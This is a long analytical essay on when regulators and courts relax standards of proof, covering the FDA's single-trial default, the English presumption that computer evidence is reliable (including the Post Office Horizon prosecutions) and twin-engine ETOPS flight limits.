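Patients and doctors, however, need to know how many *approved* drugs are useless, and that depends on what companies bring to the test. Let *w* be the share of candidates that work, *a* the chance that a useless drug passes, and *b* the chance that a working drug passes, which statisticians call power. Then the useless share of approvals is

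(1 − *w*)*a* / [(1 − *w*)*a* + *wb*]

When the agency requires two trials, *a*² and *b*² replace *a* and *b*. Take 1,000 candidates, with *a* at 2.5% and *b* at 90%:

| Candidates that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| 20% | Two | 162 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 60% | One | 540 | 10 | 1.8% |
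| 60% | Two | 486 | 0.25 | 0.05% |

If the FDA required only one successful trial, one in ten approvals would be a mistake if only a fifth of candidate drugs work, compared with fewer than one in fifty if three-fifths work.

The table also shows that some working drugs fail the second trial through bad luck, a drawback its defenders rarely mention. When 20% of candidates work, the second trial keeps out about 20 useless drugs and loses 18 working ones. When 60% work, it keeps out about 10 useless drugs and loses 54 working ones. A company can reduce these losses by enrolling more patients or repeating a failed trial, but that takes money and time. Dropping the second trial could therefore be a mistake when few candidates work but worthwhile when most do.

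### Are the candidates better now?

Prasad and Makary believe that drug discovery has become much more precise, but they give no figures for how many candidates work. Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell sharply enough to show up in national statistics. Imatinib is a good argument for allowing exceptions, but the FDA approved it a quarter of a century before the default changed, so it is weak evidence that the average candidate has improved since.

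Trial success rates offer a partial test of this question. On the assumptions in the table, 20% of pivotal trials would succeed if 20% of candidates worked, and 55% would succeed if 60% worked. The trade group BIO estimates that about 58% of drugs entering the last phase of testing went on to an application for approval, both in 2006–2015 and in 2011–2020. The two periods overlap, and filing an application is not quite the same as succeeding in a trial. Still, the figures suggest that late-stage candidates were already fairly good and were not getting much better. That would make the one-trial default easier to defend than its critics suppose, though not for the reason its proponents gave.

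An average success rate also hides large differences between fields. In Alzheimer's disease, almost every late-stage candidate failed for nearly two decades, so requiring only one trial would be much more dangerous there than for a new member of a well-understood class of antibiotics. The FDA is better placed than anyone to calculate each field's success rate. Outsiders can do less because, as Narayan and colleagues point out, the agency publishes little about drugs it evaluated but did not approve.

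Under the one-trial rule, the confirmatory evidence is usually weaker than a second trial would be. With the numbers above, a working drug is 36 times as likely as a useless one to pass a second trial (0.9 divided by 0.025). Animal experiments and a plausible mechanism rarely separate good drugs from bad ones so sharply, since most candidates that reach a pivotal trial have some of both. They are also the reason for placing a drug in the 60% group, so a reviewer who then treats them as confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

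The two-trial rule was also weaker in practice than the figure of 6 in 10,000 implies, because that figure applies only if the company runs just two trials. Lexchin, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19*, asked the FDA how it treats a drug that has both successful and failed trials. The agency replied that a negative trial does not generally undermine the positive ones, although a large number of negative trials could. It added that about half of all trials of effective antidepressants fail to show an effect. The paper also quotes a legal analysis, which says that a company could in theory keep running trials and stop "only after 2 positive trials have been accumulated".

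A company that ran five trials of a useless drug would have about a 0.59% chance of getting at least two successes. With ten trials, the chance would be about 2.46%, almost the same as the error rate of a single honest trial. Repetition adds even more risk under a one-trial rule, since a useless drug has a 12% chance of at least one success in five trials. The FDA told Lexchin and colleagues that failed trials would worry it more where there was only one positive study. Under the new default, reviewers therefore need to know about every trial a company has run.

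A regulator can also accept one trial without weakening the statistical standard if it demands a stricter result. A single trial with a significance level of 0.000625 would pass as few useless drugs as two ordinary trials do. It would need about 1.9 times as many patients as one ordinary trial to keep 90% power, so it would cost almost as much as two, but 90% of working drugs would pass, compared with 81% under two trials. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA commissioner Robert Califf said that many of the large heart-disease trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical criteria behind the two-trial rule.

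European regulators have taken a similar approach. The European Medicines Agency has accepted applications based on a single trial since 2001, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, but it wants statistical evidence "considerably stronger" than the usual threshold. In September 2026, its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

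### The critics and the draft guidance

Much of the early criticism was about how Makary and Prasad had made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked Al-Faruque who had been consulted and what data "drove the decision". He thought a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for a detailed study, and warned that it might make the agency less predictable for companies. Richard Pazdur, who had long directed the FDA's cancer centre and briefly its drug centre, had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and the way it became public contributed to his decision to leave. Califf found the scientific factors in the article reasonable and noted that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial, but said that a policy needed more explanation than a journal article could give.

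Prasad and Makary argue that the announcement is more than a formality, despite Califf's point, because people tend to stick with the default. They are probably right, and the default also affects the burden of proof. Under the old convention, a company had to explain why one trial was enough. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

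The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance is more careful than the February article. It offers companies two main ways to rely on one trial. They can supply strong confirmatory evidence, normally from controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Or they can run a "highly persuasive" trial with a broad group of patients, an outcome that matters to patients (such as survival), and consistent results across subgroups. In that case, the early data that justified starting the trial may be enough confirmation. The double-counting problem arises with this second option, although requiring a stronger trial makes it less serious.

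The agency also recognises that prior odds matter. When a drug is unlikely to work, for example because scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism, the usual significance level "may not adequately limit" false positives, and reviewers may expect a stricter one. The FDA gives no numbers. By the formula above, the agency would need a level of about 0.004, six times stricter than usual, to keep useless drugs at 1.8% of approvals in a field where only 20% of candidates work.

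But the FDA also says it may accept a laxer level for serious or rare diseases without good treatments. A fatal disease that nobody understands fits both descriptions. The agency leaves such cases to early discussions with the company, where patients' desperation and the company's interests will both favour the laxer level. Arnold & Porter suggest companies ask for worked examples of when each level would apply.

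The FDA also notes that two trials with the same design can share the same flaw, a weakness of the old two-trial convention that the arithmetic leaves out. Two trials with different designs may therefore be more persuasive than two identical ones. A single trial, however large, lacks the protection that a second, different trial gives against flaws in its design.

The guidance was still a draft on 3 December 2026, according to Clinical Supply Leader, although comments had closed on 22 September. Both men who wrote the February article have since left their posts. Makary resigned in May, before the draft came out, so the policy evidently has support beyond him. *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the administration named Sara Brenner, a former deputy commissioner, as acting head of the agency on 30 November. She replaces Kyle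 Diamantas, whose resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Acting heads can usually serve for only about seven months, so Brenner may leave the final guidance to a successor.

### Proof that comes after approval

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug first and finish proving its benefit later. This can save lives if later trials confirm the benefit, but a company already selling its drug has less reason to finish those trials quickly. Patients who can get the drug from a doctor also have less reason to join a trial in which they may receive a placebo.

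In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the company's confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, most of them outside the United States, found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested this, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023.

Late trials are common as well. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 drug applications that had accelerated approval but unfinished confirmatory trials. About a third had at least one trial past its original completion date. Some of these drugs will turn out to work, but until the trials finish, patients and insurers are paying for a benefit that nobody has confirmed.

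Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it. Here the standard rose after experience showed that the previous one was too weak. Narayan and colleagues think the reform may help, but they also describe the FDA's record of enforcing a simpler rule, which requires companies to post the results of many trials within a year of finishing them or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. By 2021 the FDA had sent four notices of noncompliance and collected none of an estimated $19 billion in potential fines.

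Prasad and Makary said that the one-trial default would come with a new effort to collect data on drugs already in use. Califf thought this would be important but noted that their article gave no details. Such data could reveal side effects that a single trial was too small to detect. They are much less suited to showing whether a drug works, because doctors do not choose at random who gets it, which is why Congress asked for controlled trials in 1962. A company that wins ordinary approval on one trial also does not take on the duty to run another, as it would under accelerated approval, so if the first result was due to chance, it may be years before anyone finds out.

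## Computer records in criminal courts

Since 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relies on a computer record has not had to prove anything about the computer unless somebody produces evidence against it. This is a weaker requirement than the one for drug companies, which have to prove something about their product at least once.

The rule is older than computers. English judges presumed that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there was evidence to the contrary. The legal commentator David Allen Green explains this traditional wording in *Computer says guilty* (2023). Courts trusted a police car's speedometer on this basis in 1950 and a set of traffic lights in 1964. This was sensible because many people use such devices every day and would soon notice failures, so the judges were in effect relying on the devices' service history.

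Parliament took the opposite approach to computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to *The Law Commission and section 69*, by the software testing consultant James Christie (2023), a court could admit a computer-produced document only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

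The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided how much proof was needed that a computer was working properly in *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case reported in 1993. The defendant claimed to have paid for the goods. A store detective had searched the till rolls, found no matching sale, and told the court that the tills were working. Lord Griffiths accepted this evidence and thought it would "very rarely be necessary to call an expert". A witness who knew what the computer was supposed to do could testify that it was doing it. Christie cites a textbook's objection that the store detective could explain how prices got onto a till roll, but not whether the software had listed the purchases correctly.

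The same ruling applied section 69 to all computer documents, including some that lower courts had thought exempt. The burden of proof therefore stayed where it was and covered more records, but the proof required fell to almost nothing. Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner, complained in letters to the trade press in January 1993 that courts would assume "it's been printed by a computer, so it must be true".

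### Why the Law Commission wanted section 69 repealed

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed repealing section 69 without replacing it in a 1995 consultation paper, and recommended the same in its 1997 report. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Once the repeal took effect in April 2000, the old presumption about mechanical instruments applied to computers as well.

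The Commission gave five reasons. It believed that section 69 did not address the main source of error, people entering wrong data. Computer systems were becoming too complex for anyone to certify. A party relying on a record from somebody else's computer, such as a bank's, could not vouch for it. The section covered a printout handed to the court but not the same figures when an expert witness relied on them. Finally, a court had rejected breath-test evidence because the clock on the testing machine was wrong, though the House of Lords reversed that ruling before the final report appeared.

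Some of the Commission's case against section 69 was fair. After *Shephard*, the section was close to a formality, but it still took time and occasionally gave a guilty driver a chance to avoid conviction. The argument from complexity is much odder. If nobody can examine a system well enough to certify it, courts have a reason to trust its output less, yet the Commission treated this as a reason to drop the requirement.

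Christie found that the experts the Commission cited had argued for something else. The Commission based its claim about wrong data on one sentence by Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, who had written that most computer error is either easy to detect or comes from what people type in. Tapper was criticising a different statute, on civil cases, which he found "extraordinarily lax" because it admitted records without any check on whether the person who supplied the information knew it to be true. In another article the Commission cited, he called the results of the criminal statute "satisfactory".

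The Commission also quoted a 1982 book by Alistair Kelman and Richard Sizer, who doubted that the manager of a large computer system could know enough to swear that it was working. They proposed a sworn statement in seven parts, covering the manager's qualifications, the equipment, the quality of its components, the testing of any custom software, the logging of updates, security, and how the particular printout was produced. An organisation could keep the first six parts on file and add the seventh when it needed to go to court. Stephen Castell, the Commission's source on complexity, also wanted new safeguards.

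Christie accuses the Commission of misunderstanding or misrepresenting all of these people. The charge looks sound in Tapper's case but is weaker for the others, who had described the problems the Commission quoted them on. The Commission was free to prefer a different remedy, but it should have told readers that these experts had proposed their own. Christie's best point, which does not depend on the quotations, is that people usually fix errors that are easy to spot, so the errors that reach court are mostly ones nobody spotted.

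Familiarity seems to have played a part. In the breath-test appeal in 1997, Lord Hoffmann thought it well known that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to tell whether a computer is working properly. Anyone who uses a computer learns to recognise a frozen screen, but this doesn't teach them to detect an accounting program that records a payment twice without showing an error.

Convenience probably mattered at least as much. Christie lists five organisations that asked the Commission to repeal section 69 without replacement: the Post Office, the Inland Revenue, British Telecom, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Department of Trade and Industry. Most of them either prosecuted people or regularly supplied evidence to those who did, and repeal stood to save them work. The Post Office's response, dated 31 July 1995, was the earliest, but it supported a proposal that the Commission had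 already published, and the Post Office's Horizon system was not yet in use.

### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu and its subsidiary ICL built for Post Office branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches as self-employed contractors, came under pressure to cover any shortfall it showed. Between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The Post Office brought most of the Horizon cases itself, as a private prosecutor.

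Convictions thus rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. This would have looked like a warning to anyone who suspected the software, but people who trusted Horizon could conclude that it was catching thieves whom the older methods had missed. The system's service history was therefore almost worthless as evidence of its reliability, because when Horizon reported a false shortfall and the Post Office prosecuted, the software's failure was recorded as somebody's crime.

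Even a fairly reliable system could have produced these numbers. The Post Office had more than 11,000 branches throughout the period. If each drew up its accounts once a month, they produced at least 132,000 sets of accounts a year. Software that got 99.95% of them right would still have produced 66 false sets a year, more than the average number of people convicted each year. Nobody knows the true error rate, and many of Horizon's errors were small or were later corrected. But prosecutors picked out the branches whose accounts did not balance, and Horizon's general reliability was very little evidence of theft at those branches.

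In principle, a defendant needed only some evidence of a fault, after which the presumption should no longer apply and the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that such evidence is "unlikely to be available without access to the computer system". Fujitsu had the records, and Christie reports that legal aid did not cover the experts who could have challenged them. One Horizon bug showed users that their branch's account balanced while the central system recorded a discrepancy for which they were liable, and no sub-postmaster could have discovered this from the branch.

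Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did have an expert. Her lawyers argued repeatedly that the Post Office had not disclosed enough for a fair trial, but the judges let the case go ahead. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence in support of Horizon. In late 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

The evidence came out only when Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants brought a civil case against the Post Office, with money from a commercial funder. Their experts were able to study Fujitsu's own records of errors. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, and Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster knowing. He compared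 the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. Civil courts had also lost their equivalent of section 69 in 1995, but according to Mayer Brown no presumption replaced it there.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without reviewing each case. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people.

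### Would section 69 have helped?

The Ministry of Justice's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) attributes the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" rather than to the presumption. The Ministry adds that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court.

There is a lot of evidence for this view. According to notes reproduced in the *Bates* judgment, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed the balancing bug in 2010 and worried that it might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for the system in court had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Andrew Green's *The justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material* also describes secret hearings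 in which Post Office lawyers argued that releasing material about Horizon would be against the public interest.

However, the presumption makes non-disclosure easier. Prosecutors have to hand over material that might undermine their case or help the defence. If everyone assumes the computer was working, and the defendant cannot say what went wrong with it, a supplier's list of software faults looks irrelevant. A prosecutor who has to prove the system was working can hardly call that list irrelevant. The ministry concedes in the same press release that changing the presumption could make defendants better able to question the evidence against them.

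It is harder to say whether section 69 itself would have helped any defendants. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought that most of the victories defendants had won on computer evidence "hinged on this". His example was John Munden, a police officer who told his bank that money had disappeared from his account. A magistrates' court convicted Munden in 1994 of attempting to obtain money by deception. The case collapsed on appeal, when the bank refused to provide evidence for its claims about its computers. But section 69 was also in force when the magistrates convicted him, and it did not prevent that conviction.

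The best test of section 69 may be Capture, a program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon replaced it. The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over shortfalls in the Capture years, when section 69 was still law. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told Parliament in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 such cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government had agreed to pay compensation, but the Post Office was opposing the first appeal, brought on behalf of a woman who had since died. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June that there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. If the courts agree, section 69 will have failed to protect at least some defendants in almost the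 same position as those accused because of Horizon.

Section 69, as Lord Griffiths read it, would probably have changed little in an ordinary Horizon case. The Post Office could have called a manager to say the system was working, and many defendants pleaded guilty before anyone tested the evidence. Elkington (2025), in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, likewise argues that bringing the section back would not resolve the problems the scandal exposed.

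It might have helped someone like Misra, who fought the case, because the Post Office would have had to show that any fault in Horizon had not affected her figures. That would have given the judge a strong reason to order the Post Office to produce a list of faults. Lord Griffiths had also said that the evidence should suit the needs of the case, so a judge could have asked for more about a national computer network than about a shop till. But the Post Office did call a Fujitsu witness at Misra's trial, and this did not help her because he did not tell the court about the bugs.

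For systems like Horizon, the repeal still reduced the proof required without good reason, because the Commission had no evidence about software that was barely in use when it reported. Its case for repeal is much stronger for text messages and phone records, since the other person in the conversation often has a copy and can contradict a false one. The Commission was wrong to apply the same presumption to both kinds of record.

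### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence. The ministry asked how the law should define computer evidence, and whether to separate general digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that software has generated.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that section 69 and the presumption were both out of date. It proposed three tiers of scrutiny, with the burden on the prosecution. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, wrote in *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025) that "practitioners will adjust" if the presumption were removed, and it expected courts to settle quickly what proof they needed.

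The government had still not announced a decision when the Victims and Courts Bill reached the House of Lords. On 11 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, moved an amendment to restore section 69. According to Parallel Parliament, she argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases. The law reform charity JUSTICE also argued for admissibility requirements in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

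The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants", according to Parallel Parliament. She objected that section 69 would now cover text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the police's own computer, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. The courts worked under section 69 for about 14 years, but they saw far less digital evidence then. Levitt saw a "very different case" for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. Such a rule would have covered many Horizon defendants without affecting most routine records.

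Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and returned on 10 March with a more flexible one. It would have abolished the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have removed most of the routine paperwork that worried the minister.

By then, however, Levitt had told the amendment's supporters that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long championed the sub-postmasters, read out comparisons from a letter she had sent him that day. According to Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure. He said that none of these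 countries' criminal courts had ground to a halt. This is a good answer to the fear of a standstill, but it doesn't show how thorough the checks are. India's procedure relies on a certificate, which can become as much of a formality as the store detective's evidence.

Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, trusting the minister to follow through on the rules and on guidance for prosecutors. Arbuthnot said that the plan left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron, another supporter, called it a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could make a case without proper access to the system.

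The presumption appears to still be in force in early December 2026. In September the government's page for the call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), still listed it as closed, with no outcome, and the government that issued it had left office. Disclosure reform has moved faster. In July the Home Office published *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), its response to two independent reviews. That focus on disclosure fits the official view of what went wrong with Horizon, though better disclosure rules will help defendants less if courts keep presuming that the computer was working properly.

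### DNA profiles and Rule 707 in the United States

American courts raised their standard for DNA profiles after they began accepting them. Prosecutors started using the profiles in 1987, and for about two years courts admitted them with little challenge. Defence lawyers rarely understood the method and struggled to find scientists who would testify against it.

This changed with *People v. Castro* (1989), a double murder case in New York. A private laboratory, Lifecodes, reported that blood on the defendant's watch matched one of the victims, and put the odds of a coincidence at less than one in 100 million. Partway through a 12-week pretrial hearing, scientists who had testified for opposing sides met without the lawyers and agreed that the data were not good enough to say whether the samples matched. The judge excluded the evidence of a match. Castro later pleaded guilty, so Lifecodes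 may well have been right about the blood even though its data did not prove a match.

Later that year the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected results from another laboratory because it had not met appropriate standards. In the early 1990s geneticists argued over how to calculate the odds of a chance match, and some courts excluded the figures until the geneticists could agree. The National Research Council reported on the dispute in 1992 and 1996, and in 1994 Congress provided for national quality standards. By the time courts went back to admitting DNA profiles routinely, they had evidence that was unavailable in 1988, so the relaxation was warranted, at least for good samples from one person.

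Castro's lawyers succeeded where Misra's failed because they could obtain the laboratory's raw results and find independent scientists to read them. Disputes over access have since extended to the software that laboratories use to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant's experts be given access to the source code of one such program, TrueAllele.

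Rule 707, a proposed addition to the Federal Rules of Evidence, would have dealt with such programs more generally. An expert witness in a federal court must have enough data and a reliable method, and must have applied the method reliably to the case. Rule 707 would have set the same test for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if that kind of evidence would normally need one. Its exception for simple scientific instruments resembled the old English presumption from before computers.

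The judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says the proposal "did not survive" the process. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the wider project on AI evidence. The objections include the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI, and are similar to those Levitt raised in the Lords.

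Bellin thinks American evidence rules are mostly adequate, because an expert who relies on an AI tool already has to show that it is reliable. The gap is in testimony from non-experts. At present, he writes, no rule directly stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

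## Two requests to relax airline rules: twin-engine ocean flights and a single pilot

English courts began to presume that computers worked before anyone had counted how often they failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, was more careful with twin-engine airliners. If one engine fails, the plane can fly on the other, but if that one also fails before the plane reaches an airport, the plane can only glide. American regulators have therefore long limited how far from an airport such a plane may fly.

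In 1936 US regulators required landing fields every 100 miles along a route, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). In 1953 they told airlines to keep planes with two or three engines within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, and in 1964 they exempted three-engine planes. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of 1953, and by the 1980s some twin-engine jets could carry as much and fly as far as older planes with three or four engines. But the 60-minute limit kept these twin-engine jets off the most direct ocean routes. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes "increasing pressure from the airline industry" to relax the limit.

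### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

The FAA relaxed the limit in stages. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes more widely in June 1985, and 180 minutes in December 1988. The programme became known as ETOPS, then short for extended twin-engine operations. In 2000, again at the industry's request, the FAA allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when the usual diversion airports were unavailable. In 2007 it allowed more than 180 minutes on other routes.

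Airlines normally needed a year's experience with a plane before flying it on 120-minute routes, and from 1988 they needed another year on those routes before moving up to 180 minutes. The worldwide fleet with the same airframe and engine also had to have accumulated about 250,000 engine-hours.

The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) had FAA specialists review each significant engine failure and its cause, then judge whether the chance of losing both engines for unrelated reasons was at most 1 in 100 million per hour. It set no fixed limit on engine shutdowns, but the FAA added numerical limits in 1988. The rates below are in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over 12 months.

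| Maximum time from an airport | Year the FAA first allowed it | Limit for the worldwide fleet | Airline's own rate that triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 (from 1988) | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific | 2000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes, other routes | 2007 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A type of plane with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 could start at 120 minutes, but only if its manufacturer listed the fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. The FAA demanded more reliable engines each time it let twin-engine planes fly farther from an airport, except in the North Pacific.

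### How likely is a second failure?

Let *λ* be the chance that an engine shuts down in an hour of running, and *T* the length of the diversion in hours. The chance that the remaining engine stops during the diversion is 1 − e^(−*λT*), which is very close to *λT* when *λT* is small. At the 180-minute limit of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, *λ* is 0.00002. For a three-hour diversion, the chance is

0.00002 × 3 = 0.00006

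or about 1 in 17,000. This is the risk after one engine has already stopped. The chance that one of the two stops in any given hour is 2*λ*, so the risk of losing both, per hour of flight, is

2*λ* × *λT* = 2 × 0.00002 × 0.00006 = 0.0000000024

or about 1 in 400 million. The estimate is pessimistic in one way, because it treats the plane as three hours from an airport for the whole flight. It is optimistic in another, because the remaining engine has to work harder.

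With the 120-minute limit of 0.05 and a two-hour diversion, the same formula gives exactly 1 in 100 million, the FAA's figure from 1985. At a rate of 0.01, a plane could be 50 hours from an airport before the risk rose that high. The FAA therefore had good reason to decide in 2007 that, at this rate, engine reliability need no longer limit how far a twin could fly from an airport. Cargo fires happen about once in 10 million flight hours, about 40 times as often as the double failure calculated above. The fire suppression system must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

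Nobody could have shown a risk of 1 in 100 million directly, because by the rule of three that would take about 300 million flight hours without a double failure. Single shutdowns are common enough to count, but a fleet right at the 0.02 limit would have only about five in 250,000 engine-hours. With so few events, the true rate could easily be twice the measured one. A double failure would then be about four times as likely, or roughly 1 in 100 million, so the 180-minute limit leaves about enough room for this uncertainty.

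The calculation also holds only if the two failures are unrelated. If the cause of one shutdown in 100 also stops the other engine before the plane can land, the chance of a second failure is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 17,000. The risk of losing both engines then rises to about 1 in 2.5 million per flight hour. More reliable engines also help less in this case, because halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk from unrelated failures to a quarter but only halves the risk from shared causes.

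Shared causes have stopped both engines on twin-engine airliners. In 1983 one ran out of fuel and glided to a landing in North America because the ground crew had not loaded enough. In August 2001 another landed without power in the eastern Atlantic after its crew failed to recognise a fuel leak. The FAA wrote of the two safe landings, "We were extremely lucky". A low shutdown rate would not have predicted either accident.

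The FAA uses separate rules to try to keep a single cause from stopping both engines. Airlines should avoid doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit, such as replacing both oil filters, because a mechanic may make the same mistake on both. If they cannot avoid it, they must use separate mechanics or have a second qualified person supervise, and then check the work before the plane flies far from an airport. In 2007 the FAA also began requiring a low-fuel warning, but it exempted existing twin-engine designs on routes of up to 180 minutes, which is a weak point because those planes can run out of fuel too.

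### What happens when the rate worsens

Under the 1985 circular, FAA offices were to make sure an airline fixed its problems promptly if reliability slipped, or withdraw its authorisation. Under the current rules, an airline whose shutdown rate passes the trigger has to look for shared or systemic causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. If the FAA finds such a cause in the airline's programme, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval. If the worldwide shutdown rate for a type of plane exceeds the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and can issue a binding order that requires fixes or withdraws the type's approval.

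The FAA has promised not to revoke an airline's approval only because its engine-shutdown rate is high. This is statistically sound, because automatic revocation would mostly punish small airlines for bad luck. An airline with ten twin-engine planes, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the strictest worldwide limit, and keeps it there for 12 months. An airline with 100 such planes could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit.

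The drawback is that somebody still has to decide what a high shutdown rate means, and could keep excusing it, as NASA did with the damage to the shuttle's O-rings. ETOPS is better protected against this because the regulator does not run the flights and airlines must report every shutdown within 96 hours, even if the plane was nowhere near an ocean.

The relaxation seems to have been warranted. According to the FAA, ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, half the lowest rate the agency had once thought possible. The FAA credits much of this improvement to ETOPS itself, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to fix recurring faults. Engines would probably have improved anyway, though perhaps not as fast.

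Later approvals relied less on experience. For the Boeing 777, the FAA created a route to approval that required no service history. The manufacturer had to show that the new plane avoided the design flaws of earlier ones, and put it through rigorous ground and flight tests. The FAA also let airlines replace the year of experience with other evidence of competence, and by 2008 it had granted most of the later approvals this way. Manufacturers using the new route still had to design for the same shutdown rates, but the worldwide limit did not apply until the fleet had run for 250,000 engine-hours. Until then, passengers relied on the tests and on the FAA's experience with other aircraft.

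In 2007 the FAA also raised its standard for passenger planes with three or four engines, by applying some ETOPS rules to flights more than 180 minutes from an airport. Operators and manufacturers argued from 35 years of experience that such rules were unnecessary. The FAA cited a Boeing study of a four-engine plane on a 16-hour flight. If the plane lost cabin pressure between about 7 and 12 hours after take-off, it would have to descend to thicker air, where it would burn more fuel, and could not reach either end of its route. Boeing had an interest in the outcome because its twin-engine planes competed with four-engine ones, but the fuel calculation is easy to check. The 35 years of experience were a poor guide because airlines had begun flying more remote routes while some of the old diversion airports were closing. The FAA exempted cargo planes with more than two engines from most of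 the rule because it could not justify the cost.

### One pilot awake on a long flight

More recently, aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to relax the rule that airliners need two pilots at the controls. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to fly the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting, and the change would let airlines carry fewer. A more ambitious proposal would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

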